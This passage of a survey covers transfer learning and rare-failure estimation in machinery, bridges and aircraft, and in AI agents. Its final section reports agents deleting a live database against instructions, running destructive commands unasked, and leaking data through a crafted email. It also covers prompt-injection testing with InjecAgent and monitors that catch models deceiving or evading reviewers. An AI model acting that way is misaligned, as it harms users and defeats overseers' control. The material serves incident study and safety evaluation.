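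Continual adaptation can hide a fault, as can the monthly retraining of that satellite detector, because the network may learn the fault as normal. Sun and Fink reduce this risk by separating control settings, such as those an operator chooses, from sensor readings. They treat a change in the settings as a new operating condition that the network should adapt to. This helps if faults appear only in the sensor readings. But if an automatic controller opens a valve further to make up for a leak, the changed setting is a symptom of the fault. Sun and Fink's method outperformed earlier ones at two facilities that handle mixed flows.

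### Refrigerators with different sensors

The two bearings had matching sensors, but machines in a real fleet often have different ones. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* studies this problem using 27 simulated refrigerators, each with 15 to 20 sensors. Every refrigerator has sensors for basic quantities, but only some have sensors for vibration, pressure or humidity. The researchers trained a shared model on 17 refrigerators and used the other ten as targets. The simulation produced six types of failure, such as a worn compressor or a leaking door seal, each after gradual degradation.

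The researchers made a common list of 25 sensor readings so that every refrigerator would have the same inputs. If a refrigerator lacks a sensor, or the sensor stops working, they enter its reading as zero. Because a zero could also be a real temperature of 0 °C, the model receives a second list of 25 numbers, called a mask, with a 1 for each valid reading and a 0 for each missing one. Another 15 inputs describe the refrigerator's circumstances, such as its age and the time since its last maintenance, for a total of 65 inputs at each moment.

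The mask prevents the model from treating a missing reading as a real one, but it can't supply the missing information. If a failure affects only the pressure, no model will predict it on a refrigerator without a pressure sensor.

A neural network compresses the recent inputs into 32 numbers, written z_t. The failure probability then comes from a logistic regression:

p_t = logistic(b + β · z_t + a₁ · p_(t−1) + … + a_r · p_(t−r)).

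The earlier probabilities on the right make the estimate less likely to jump up and down from one minute to the next.

The researchers fit β and a on the 17 training refrigerators, then refit them for each target with a penalty for moving away from the shared values. The shared model is thus a prior, like the industry record in a nuclear plant's failure estimate. The researchers put no penalty on b, so each refrigerator can have its own overall failure rate.

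These are the totals for the ten targets, which had 59 failures:

| | Shared model | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 36 (61%) | 54 (92%) |
| False alerts | 24 | 13 |
| Average warning time | 133 hours | 101 hours |

The detection rule is strict: a failure counts as detected only if the alarm stays on until the failure occurs. The average warning was shorter after refitting, but alarms did not necessarily come later. The refitted model's average includes failures that the shared model missed, and these may have been harder to see in advance.

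The 92% probably overstates what refitting would achieve on new failures. Each target had four to nine failures, and the paper doesn't describe keeping the failures used for refitting separate from those used for testing. The researchers also chose each refrigerator's alarm threshold to give the best results. The paper gives the number of false alerts but not the running time, so a reader can't work out how often an owner would receive one.

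For a machine that has never failed, the shared model's 61% is the relevant figure, because refitting would not work. With no failures in the target's data and no penalty on b, the fit keeps improving as b falls, which pushes every failure probability towards zero. The owner would have to use the shared model as it is and choose an alarm threshold without any failures as a guide, whereas the thresholds behind the 61% were chosen with that guidance.

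The mask could also reveal which refrigerator the data came from, since there are only 17 in the training set and one may have a unique combination of sensors. If that unit failed often, the model could learn to associate its combination of sensors with failure. Tests on other refrigerators can expose this mistake, but it would improve the model's score in tests on more data from the same unit.

### The same bearing in training and testing

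Models that make this mistake often score well in published tests on bearings. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. Researchers may split one recording between the training and test sets, or they may train on a bearing at one load and test on the same bearing at another. Both are forms of data leakage, because the model can recognise the individual bearing and recall its label without learning what a fault looks like.

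Vieira and colleagues demonstrate the effect with artificial data. They gave each of 48 imaginary bearings three weak signs of its condition and one strong feature that identified the bearing. No method can classify more than 90.3% of the samples correctly from the signs of condition alone. When the same bearings appeared in training and testing, the models exceeded this limit. Leakage also made logistic regression look better than a small decision tree, but with four or more training bearings, the tree did better on bearings left out of training.

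An earlier review found that 40 of 41 studies using the most popular dataset, from Case Western Reserve University, had designs open to this kind of bias. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025, and none reported using separate bearings for training and testing. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one didn't describe its split. Five of the 18 reported 100% accuracy.

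In studies that switched to testing on physically different bearings, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60%. Part of that drop could have come from training on fewer bearings, since some were held back for testing. To check this, Vieira and colleagues also ran experiments that kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test bearings. They attribute the drop to leakage.

They then trained new models on three public datasets, keeping whole bearings apart. The false-alarm rates in this table are for an alarm threshold that detects 90% of the faults:

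| Dataset | Best average AUC | False alarms, inner-ring faults | False alarms, outer-ring faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 0.93 | 7% | 8% |
| Case Western | 0.85 | 27% | 42% |
| Paderborn | 0.80 | 24% | 60% |

Cage faults, the kind in the two-bearing experiment, were the hardest to detect in the Ottawa data, with a false-alarm rate of 46%.

How a laboratory made a dataset affects what a model can learn from it. At Case Western, researchers cut small pits into bearings with electric sparks and recorded only one pair of healthy bearings. A model can therefore learn to recognise that pair instead of what healthy bearings have in common. The Paderborn dataset includes bearings with artificial damage and bearings worn out in accelerated tests, and models trained on the artificial damage did poorly on the worn bearings. The Ottawa researchers recorded each of 20 bearings when it was healthy,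 slightly damaged and badly damaged, so recognising an individual bearing is less useful for predicting its label.

More recordings of the same few bearings do not solve the problem. Vieira and colleagues varied the number of training bearings in the Ottawa data while keeping the amount of training roughly constant, and the models did better when the samples came from more bearings. The Paderborn dataset has far more recordings than Ottawa, but the subset they used has only 17 bearings.

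The original Paderborn study reported 98.3% accuracy with separate bearings. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce this result, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

### Models trained on many machines

If variety among bearings matters so much, combining datasets should help. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, built a general-purpose model from ten public datasets. It combines vibration signals, images of their frequency content and written descriptions of the machine, and processes them with a language model. Its output is either "normal" or one of four types of fault. The results depend greatly on the test:

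| Test | Correct fault type | Correctly normal or faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all ten datasets | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| New dataset, no labelled examples | 20% to 63% | 63% to 91% |
| New dataset, five labelled examples per fault and condition | 57% to 100% | 77% to 100% |

The random split puts samples from the same bearings into training and testing, so the 99.4% is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a new machine. The second row is closer to the situation of an owner whose machine has never failed. On its worst dataset, the model did no better than the 20% expected from picking one of the five answers at random. It did best on a dataset whose bearing type and speed resembled those in some of the training data.

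The model was better at distinguishing normal from faulty running, but 71% of the samples in the mixed test set were faulty, so labelling every sample faulty would have scored 71%. The model may have done no better than that on some of the new datasets.

Zou and colleagues also tested the model at new speeds and loads on machines it had been trained on. They conclude that it works well within the range of conditions in the training data and worse outside it. One dataset fits this conclusion poorly, because the model was right 88% of the time at the lowest speed but only 57% of the time at a speed in the middle of the range.

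A few labelled examples raised accuracy from 20% to 96% on one dataset. Zou and colleagues took these examples from up to three operating conditions and tested the model on the rest of the same dataset. The examples and the test samples may therefore come from the same bearings, in which case part of the improvement could be leakage.

The same doubt applies to *An LLM-based Two-Stage Transformer Framework for Cross-Domain Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, in which Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on three datasets and adapted it to a fourth. With 10% of the fourth dataset's samples labelled, the model averaged 93% across four targets and scored 100% on the Case Western data. The paper describes splitting the data by sample, not by bearing. Ten percent of the Case Western data is about 765 samples from at most a few dozen bearings, so a random selection would almost certainly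 include samples from nearly every bearing in the test set.

A stricter test would adapt the model on some of the target's bearings and test it on others. Most public datasets have too few bearings for this to give precise results. In the Paderborn data, for example, only five bearings have natural damage to the outer ring alone, so holding back two for testing leaves three for adaptation. Even with enough bearings, the test would apply only to machines with recorded faults, because the adaptation uses labelled faults from the target.

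## Bridges and aircraft wings: deciding whether data from another structure will help

Structural health monitoring (SHM) uses sensors to look for damage in bridges, aircraft and other structures, usually from changes in how they vibrate. Readings from a healthy bridge are enough to detect that something has changed, but a model needs labelled examples of damage to work out where the damage is or how bad it is. Most bridges have no such examples, because researchers can run a bearing until it breaks but don't damage a bridge in service to collect data.

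Population-based structural health monitoring takes these examples from other structures. There are many bridges to draw on. The UK's main highways agency managed 9,392 of them in 2020, according to *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (Poole, Dervilis and colleagues, 2025). But two bridges rarely have the same design, so data from one seldom fits another without adjustment.

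*A population-based SHM methodology for heterogeneous structures* (Gardner, Bull and colleagues, 2022) calls a population homogeneous if its members are nominally identical, like turbines of the same model on a wind farm, and heterogeneous if they differ in design, like helicopters built to one specification and then customised for each buyer. In a homogeneous population, a label such as "crack at the root of the blade" means the same thing on every turbine, but in a heterogeneous one, a label may have no equivalent on another structure. For example, a label for damage to a bridge's fourth span has no equivalent on a three-span bridge.

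Structures built to the same design still differ in manufacture and surroundings, and a single structure can change over time. Gardner, Bull and colleagues explain in *Overcoming the problem of repair in structural health monitoring* that a repair changes how a structure responds, both when it is healthy and when it is damaged. Labels recorded before the repair may therefore no longer fit the structure afterwards.

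### Comparing structures by their parts

Before transferring data, engineers can check which parts of two structures correspond. They divide each structure into simple elements, such as beams and plates, and list how these connect to one another and to the ground. They then turn this list into a graph, with a node for each element and a line for each connection. A search algorithm finds the largest connected piece that appears in both graphs with the same connections. Engineers can also require matching elements to have the same material or shape.

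Gardner and colleagues compared an aircraft wing that has nine inspection panels with one that has five. Counting the support that holds each wing, the graphs have ten and six nodes, and the largest shared piece has six. A common similarity score, the Jaccard index, divides the shared nodes by all the distinct nodes, here 6/(10 + 6 − 6), or 0.6. (The paper lists 0.6 as a distance, but it appears to be the similarity.)

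A match of this kind shows that a location on one structure has a counterpart on the other, but not that damage in the two places changes the vibration in the same way. The wing graphs left out dimensions and materials, and represented an aircraft's fuselage and a steel test frame as the same kind of support.

The details to compare depend on what engineers want to transfer. Tomassini, García-Macías and Ubertini (2025), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks*, transferred a neural network from a 340-metre bridge in Perugia to a 122.5-metre one in Granada. They required both bridges to have the same number of spans and the same relative positions for the 20 deck regions where the network represents damage. The network imitates a slow structural simulation, and all the damage was simulated. The transfer therefore reduces the number of simulations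 needed for the second bridge but provides no data on real damage. Even if the decks match well, the network has no separate region for a weakened pier.

A low score does not rule out transfer either. In *When does a bridge become an aeroplane?*, Dardeno, Bull and colleagues (2024) simulated a simple bridge and a simple aeroplane, then gradually changed the shape and materials to create structures in between. In some cases, transfer between the very different structures improved predictions.

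### From a Gnat wing to a Piper wing

Gardner and colleagues compared a wing from a Gnat trainer with one from a Piper Tomahawk. Earlier researchers couldn't damage either wing, so they removed inspection panels one at a time instead. They vibrated the wing with a shaker while pairs of sensors measured how the vibration travelled across each panel at 1,024 frequencies, and they made 100 recordings for each missing panel. Gardner and colleagues tried to identify which panel was missing from the Piper using labels only from the Gnat.

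There are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5, or 15,120, ways to match five of the Gnat's panels to the Piper's five in order. The graph comparison left four. For each one, the researchers put the two wings' normal readings on the same scale, used an algorithm to align the readings from missing panels, and gave each Piper reading the label of the most similar Gnat readings. The last two columns show how far apart the two datasets were by two statistical measures that need no labels:

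| Gnat panels matched to Piper panels 1 to 5 | F-score on the Piper | Rank of domain | Mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 9, 8, 7 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 1, 6, 9, 8, 7 | 0.4 | 3.16 | 0.08 |
| 2, 6, 9, 8, 7 | 0.2 | 1.07 | 0.12 |
| 3, 6, 9, 8, 7 | 0.6 | 1.51 | 0.10 |

Transfer using the first match identified every missing panel. Guessing without labels from either wing would be right 20% of the time, while classifiers trained on the Piper's own labels had reached 98.3% in earlier work. Transfer using the third match did no better than guessing, even though it is also a valid match in the graphs.

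Gardner and colleagues describe the second match as negative transfer because the algorithm aligned the wrong panels. But negative transfer usually means doing worse than without the borrowed data, and this match's F-score is still above the guessing rate, so by that definition the transfer helped a little. Some of the other 15,116 matches were clear cases of negative transfer, with an F-score of zero, so an inspector who relied on one of them would always open the wrong panel first.

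Choosing among the four matches without the Piper's labels would have been difficult, because the two measures in the table rank them in opposite orders. The researchers chose the first match partly because a third measure also favoured it, but that measure requires the labels. They also had a physical reason, which an operator could use without them. The Gnat panels in the first match lie along the wing's trailing edge, where spars stiffen them much as the main spar stiffens the Piper's panels.

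They later ran all 15,120 matches and found almost no correlation between either label-free measure and the F-score. Both measures compare the readings as a whole, so they give the same value for all 120 orderings of the same five panels, even though at most a few of those orderings can be right.

The graphs did help, since only 92 of the 15,120 matches gave a perfect result and four chosen at random would have about a 2% chance of including one. But looser structural matches, which kept a path of five panels and the support but not all the connections, did worse on average than matches that formed no path.

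The experiment was also easier than monitoring a real wing. The alignment algorithm was given an equal number of unlabelled Piper readings for each of the five missing panels. No such readings exist for a wing that has never been damaged. The researchers also removed the normal readings before the alignment, assuming that a separate detector had already found the damage.

### Similarity and success among eight model aircraft

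Researchers can't tell from two wings whether more similar structures generally give better transfer. In *Quantifying the value of positive transfer*, Hughes, Delo and colleagues (2024) used eight laboratory aircraft with wingspans of one or two metres. The aircraft were made of different materials, and some had winglets or masses that represented engines. Each can be the source for the other seven, which gives 56 transfers. The researchers attached masses to the wing, tail or fuselage to represent damage, and used a classifier to locate it from the first two natural frequencies (the frequencies at which the structure vibrates most readily).

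The similarity score for each pair of structures combined the arrangement of parts, the size, and the stiffness and density of the material. With equal weights, the score had little correlation with the classifier's accuracy. Fitting the weights to maximize that correlation reduced the weights for the arrangement of parts and stiffness to zero, leaving only density and size.

One plausible explanation is that the "damage" was an added mass. Its effect varies with the aircraft's own mass, which depends largely on density and size. A crack reduces stiffness, so the fitted weights might not work for cracks. The researchers also fitted the weights to all 56 results, so the improved correlation is weak evidence that the weights would work for a ninth aircraft. They could have tested this by fitting the weights to the 42 transfers among seven aircraft and predicting the results for the eighth.

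Delo, Surace and Worden (2024), in *Knowledge sharing for improving damage identification across a population*, used the same models with seven natural frequencies and a more elaborate alignment. They report an F-score above 0.90 for detecting damage in each of the 56 transfers. But if they tested all six damaged conditions that Hughes and colleagues describe, six-sevenths of the test readings came from damaged aircraft, and labelling every reading as damaged would score 0.92.

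Locating the damage was harder. Accuracy was 91% for transfer between two aircraft that differed only in material, and 66% between two that differed in material, size and arrangement of parts. In the first pair, the classifier labelled some damaged fuselages as undamaged. A maintenance team would worry much more about those errors than about damage assigned to the wrong part.

### Three laboratory bridges

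Poole and colleagues used a more realistic sequence of data, in which a healthy bridge gradually develops damage. They built three bridges from one kit, each with a 3-metre deck on four supports. Moving the inner supports gave central spans of about 1.56, 1.37 and 1.29 metres. They laid wet fabric on the decks of the first two bridges and cooled them below freezing, so that the ice stiffened the decks. They imitated damage by attaching masses of 21.6 or 64.4 grams to the 30-kilogram deck, because added mass lowers the natural frequencies, as a loss of stiffness would.

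A classifier trained on one bridge performed poorly when applied directly to another. The results improved when the second bridge's readings were rescaled so that its normal data had the same average and spread as the first bridge's. The classifier was still much worse than one trained on the second bridge's own labels.

The researchers therefore treated the rescaling as a first estimate and corrected it as inspectors labelled readings from the second bridge. Their model adjusts the scale, shift and rotation that map one bridge's readings onto the other's, while a single classifier learns from both. After a few readings with the small mass on the second bridge were labelled, the classifier also became better at recognising the large mass there, although its only labelled examples of the large mass came from the source bridge.

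There was some negative transfer to the third bridge. The researchers repeated each test 100 times with different splits of the data. When the first bridge was the source, the worst tenth of the runs sometimes scored below a model that used only the third bridge's data. This is probably because the initial rescaling relied on just 14 normal readings. If these are independent and Gaussian, the true spread could be from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate, so the rescaling could place the third bridge's damage readings far from the matching readings from the source bridge.

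Labels could correct a poor start only if the model could change its first estimate substantially. Labelling left the worst cases for the third bridge almost unchanged when the model was initially weighted strongly towards the rescaling. A weaker weighting allowed the model to recover, but its early predictions about damage were close to guesses.

### Choosing which readings to label

Inspections are expensive, so Poole and colleagues also let the model choose when to request one. This is active transfer learning, which combines borrowed labels with a rule for selecting new ones. An inspector can label only the bridge's present condition, so the model has to decide as each reading arrives. It requests an inspection with probability

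η = −Σ p_c ln p_c / ln C,

where p_c is the probability it gives to condition c and C is the number of conditions. This is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it considers every condition equally likely. With four conditions and probabilities of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the chance of an inspection is 86%. If the model is 99% sure that the bridge is undamaged and divides the rest equally, the chance is 5%.

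These are the shares of readings that needed a label:

| Transfer | With borrowed data | Target data only |
|---|---|---|
| First bridge to second | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| Second bridge to first | 12.0% | 31.5% |

In the first case, borrowed data reduced labelling by 56%, and the final classifier was about as good as the one without transfer. In the second, it reduced labelling by 62%, and the final classifier was better. Much of the saving came from fewer inspections of undamaged bridges, because the model had already learned from the source data what normal readings look like. The comparison somewhat favours the model without transfer, which started with three labelled damage readings that a real operator wouldn't have.

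The method needs a limit on inspections before an operator could use it. If readings arrived every hour, a model that gave the bridge a 99% probability of being sound would still trigger an inspection about every 21 hours. Poole and colleagues acknowledge that their rule ignores the inspection budget and could use it up before serious damage appears.

If poor transfer makes the model 99% sure that a damaged bridge is sound, it can get a correcting label only through its occasional inspection requests, and lowering the request rate makes these rarer. Active learning can therefore prolong negative transfer, because the model requests the fewest inspections where it is most confident, even when it is wrong.

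### Weighing errors by their cost

A more accurate model isn't necessarily safer, because missing damage usually costs far more than an unnecessary inspection. Hughes, Poole and colleagues (2023), in *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM*, therefore judge transfer by its effect on maintenance decisions. They define the expected value of information transfer as

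EVIT = EU(with transfer) − EU(without transfer).

EU is the expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its value, scaled up to the number of readings. Costs count as negative values. Transfer is worth doing if EVIT exceeds the cost of the transfer. A negative EVIT means the transfer is expected to make decisions worse.

Suppose a bridge operator checks 1,000 readings, of which 20 come from damaged bridges. Each alarm leads to a €2,000 inspection, and each missed case of damage costs €1 million on average:

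| | Without transfer | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Damage caught, of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms, of 980 | 98 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 97.4% |
| Cost of inspections | €232,000 | €68,000 |
| Cost of missed damage | €2,000,000 | €6,000,000 |

Transfer raises accuracy by more than seven percentage points and saves €164,000 on inspections, but it misses four more cases of damage, so EVIT is about −€3.8 million. Transfer would pay only if each missed case cost less than €41,000, the cost of 20.5 inspections.

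Hughes and colleagues use a much lower ratio in their experiments, scoring a correct prediction at 5, a false alarm at −10 and missed damage at −50. On that scale, transfer raises the total in this example from 3,420 to 4,370 and appears worthwhile. A ratio of five to one may suit a laboratory demonstration, but it is hard to defend for a large road bridge. Tomassini and colleagues note that the 2018 collapse of the Morandi Bridge in Italy killed 43 people.

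### Estimating the value before the transfer

To estimate EVIT in advance, engineers must predict how accurate the transferred model will be. In *Quantifying the value of information transfer in population-based SHM* (2023), Hughes, Poole and colleagues simulated 20 systems, each with ten masses connected by springs, and ran all 380 transfers between them. They then trained a neural network that uses how similarly two systems vibrate to predict the shares of correct predictions, false alarms and missed damage. Transfer had positive value when similarity was above 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

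The similarity threshold of 0.76 depends on how accurate predictions are assumed to be without transfer. The researchers assumed that a third would be correct, a third would be false alarms and a third would miss damage, giving a value of −3,667 for 200 readings. They describe this as random labelling. But half of their readings were undamaged and the other half covered about ten types of damage, so random labels would miss damage in only about 5% of readings. The value would then be about −2,100, and the threshold would be higher.

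In their 2024 experiment, Hughes and colleagues applied the same method to the eight model aircraft and added a fourth outcome, damage assigned to the wrong part, with a value of −5. The estimated EVIT was positive at every level of similarity, and they conclude that transfer from any of the aircraft is better than none. The estimate is a fitted average, so individual transfers could still have done harm. They also found that EVIT rises with similarity, but the network's training favoured curves of that shape.

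The baseline was again random guessing, which scored −2,375 on 200 readings, while perfect predictions would score 1,000. An operator with normal data could do better by training a detector on that data alone. If the detector caught all the damage without false alarms and guessed the location, it would score about 0, which is 2,375 of the possible gain of 3,375, without borrowed labels. Real detectors aren't perfect, but much of the value credited to transfer may come from detecting damage at all, which doesn't require data from another aircraft.

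The baseline also assumes that three-quarters of readings come from damaged aircraft. If only one reading in 1,000 did, a system that never raised an alarm would score 989 out of 1,000. A transferred model that detected and located all the damage would beat that score only if it gave false alarms on fewer than about 0.4% of normal readings. If the penalty for missed damage were higher, the model could give more false alarms and still be worthwhile.

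### Predicting negative transfer without damage data

One objection to all these estimates is that measuring negative transfer requires labelled damage data from the target structure, which the operator lacks. Hughes and colleagues call this a "seemingly-fatal issue" in their paper on the decision framework.

Engineers can test transfer on structures whose damage is already labelled. They hide one structure's labels, transfer data to it from another, then count the errors against the hidden labels. Repeating this for every pair shows how accuracy varies with the similarity between the two structures. For a new structure, they measure its similarity to each source and use the earlier results to predict how accurate each transfer will be.

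This is a good reply to the claim that the risk can't be estimated at all. As the bearing example showed, two machines with identical normal data get the same detector even if they later fail in different ways. An engineer can't use practice transfers to predict which of the two a new machine will resemble, but can use them to see how often machines that looked alike when healthy differed when damaged.

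The estimate requires several labelled structures, which most operators lack. With n structures there are n(n − 1) transfers between pairs, so one structure gives none and three give six. The 56 transfers among eight aircraft also provide less evidence than 56 independent transfers would, because each aircraft takes part in 14 of them and one unusual aircraft could affect a quarter of the results.

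The new structure must also resemble the practice structures in ways that the score may not measure. Data from eight aircraft with attached masses provide no information about how well transfer works for corrosion. If all the labelled damage came from attached masses or removed panels, the predicted accuracy applies only to those changes, and an operator would have to assume that real damage affects the readings similarly.

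Inspections can eventually check the borrowed model's predictions on the structure itself. Each time an inspector finds minor damage, the operator can compare the finding with the borrowed model's prediction and with that of a model that used only local data. Poole and colleagues' results suggest that a few such labels can correct a poor alignment. But these labels arrive only after damage has begun, so until then the operator should keep an alarm based on the bridge's own normal data and not let the borrowed model override it.

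## AI agents and language models: incident records and failures too rare to test for

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending email. Hundreds of agent failures have been published, whereas few bridges have any recorded damage. The public records don't show how often agents run without failing. Developers can measure this by running an agent thousands of times before release, but the worst failures may be too rare to appear in those runs.

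### Harm and demonstrated weakness

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues agent failures made public between 2022 and early September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a quotation that establishes the event. The team left another 52 leads out of the statistics because they did not meet this standard.

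The registry separates real harm from demonstrated weakness. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as real harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. Nobody documented harm to a customer, so this counts as a demonstrated weakness. The split depends almost entirely on how a failure became public:

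| How the failure became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues focus on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, excluding cases where the system was only the target or a person acted on its output. Real harm occurred in 81 of these 336 records (24%).

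An agent that finishes its task safely doesn't get a record, so this 24% is not the chance that an agent will cause harm. Of the other 255 records, 239 describe weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated. The 81 harmful cases could have come from a million runs or from many billions.

The share of records with real harm also depends on the choice of sources. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. If researchers published another hundred demonstrations, the share would fall to 19% even if agents were no safer.

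Comparisons within the registry have the same problem. Harm appears in 8% of the records on simple assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but this difference mostly reflects how people found the failures. Only 7 of the 83 assistant records come from actual attacks or failures in use, compared with 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents. The remaining records seldom involve harm at any level of autonomy.

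### Using the records to check a test suite

The records are more useful for finding failures that a test doesn't cover. Kumar and colleagues compared them with InjecAgent, a test suite that combines 17 tools a user might call with 62 attacks, giving 1,054 cases. In each case, the tool returns text containing an attacker's instructions, and the test is whether the agent obeys them. InjecAgent does not test for failures like the 92 in the registry that involved no attacker, such as when agents ran destructive commands or published something without being asked.

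The figure of 92 somewhat overstates the gap for language models. The published breakdowns imply that 44 of these failures came from systems that do not use generative AI, mostly physical machines, which InjecAgent was never meant to test. A generative system acted in 38 of the remaining 48 failures, and 34 of those 38 involved real harm. Still, 38 documented failures are enough to justify tests without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, permissions and system state, and checking how the agent recovers from errors.

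The registry would be a poor training set for a risk model. It doesn't record what access the agent's tools had in any of the 487 cases, and for 390 of them the sources don't describe how the safeguards performed. A second reviewer checked all the labels but could see the first curator's answers, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree. The team discloses, as a conflict of interest, that it works for a company that sells agent-security products.

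### The general incident databases

Three larger databases cover AI of all kinds. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare their definitions, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe how two of them collect reports:

| Database | Size in 2026 | Main method | Harm that did not happen |
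|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents | Volunteers submit reports and editors review them | Includes near harm |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Language models sort news articles | Lists hazards separately |
| AIAAIC Repository | About 1,500 entries | Curators select public reports | Includes potential harm |

The figure for AIAAIC's size comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from the three databases to study how organisations respond to incidents. They did not remove duplicate entries for events that appeared in more than one database. They also note that news reports cover lawsuits and public statements more than companies' internal repairs.

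A larger database doesn't necessarily contain more events. The OECD monitor groups articles over a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news months later can be recorded as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

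They also show that total harm can rise while harm per conversation falls, if use grows fast enough. Using surveys, web traffic and figures from OpenAI, they estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to about 33%. The absolute numbers are probably too high, because the team took results from conversations that OpenAI had selected as challenging and applied them to all conversations of this kind. The direction of the changes is more believable, but after allowing for uncertainty the team gives only a 59% weight to the conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

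### What developers report

New laws require developers to report some incidents, but the reports may not give researchers much data. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the deadlines. The EU's AI Act allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. It covers harm that has happened but not near misses. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident includes one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition.

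None of these laws requires authorities to publish the reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Outside researchers can study the crash reports that US regulators collect on automated cars, but they may never see equivalent reports on AI agents. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely used system for reporting AI near misses.

Developers voluntarily publish some test results, often in a system card, a document released with a new model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives several examples. OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's responses to 100,000 artificial prompts and reported that the monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model tried to get around an automatic reviewer in 0.0% of samples. Unlike the incident databases, these results include a count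 of runs or a rate. But a result of zero gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of runs.

### A clean test and a daily failure

Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of showing no failures. If customers then run the agent a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. The developer also couldn't have ruled out a much higher failure rate from the test. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day.

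Running more tests lowers the upper limit on the failure rate, but slowly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on variations of school mathematics problems, with up to a million evaluations for each type of problem. Where a model never failed, the upper limit was 0.00053%, which still allows about five failures a day at a million runs a day. The 3/n rule gives 0.0003%, and the higher figure matches a 99% confidence level. The large tests also showed differences between models that smaller tests would have rated as equally good. On one type of problem, for example, two models had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

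The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of runs. Repeating one prompt provides no information about others, but a test that runs each prompt only once can miss a prompt that causes failure one time in fifty. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) therefore samples the same safety prompts many times. Models that looked similar after a few responses per prompt could have quite different failure rates after many. Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures. Broadwater cautions that repeated responses may not be independent, in which case the confidence intervals are too narrow.

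### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

A developer may want to know how dangerous the most dangerous prompt among millions would be, but a small test is unlikely to contain that prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from the most dangerous prompts in the test.

Researchers can assign each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given harmful output. This can be far too small to measure by running the prompt until it fails. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can write down one harmful sentence and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. This gives the probability that the prompt produces that sentence, even if it never did so in testing.

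Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many prompts halved the exponent, from 8 to 4. If this continues, the forecast is:

| Number of prompts | Probability for the most dangerous one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻², or 1% | Forecast |
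| 100,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% | Forecast |

The pattern comes from extreme value theory. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

ln S = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts.

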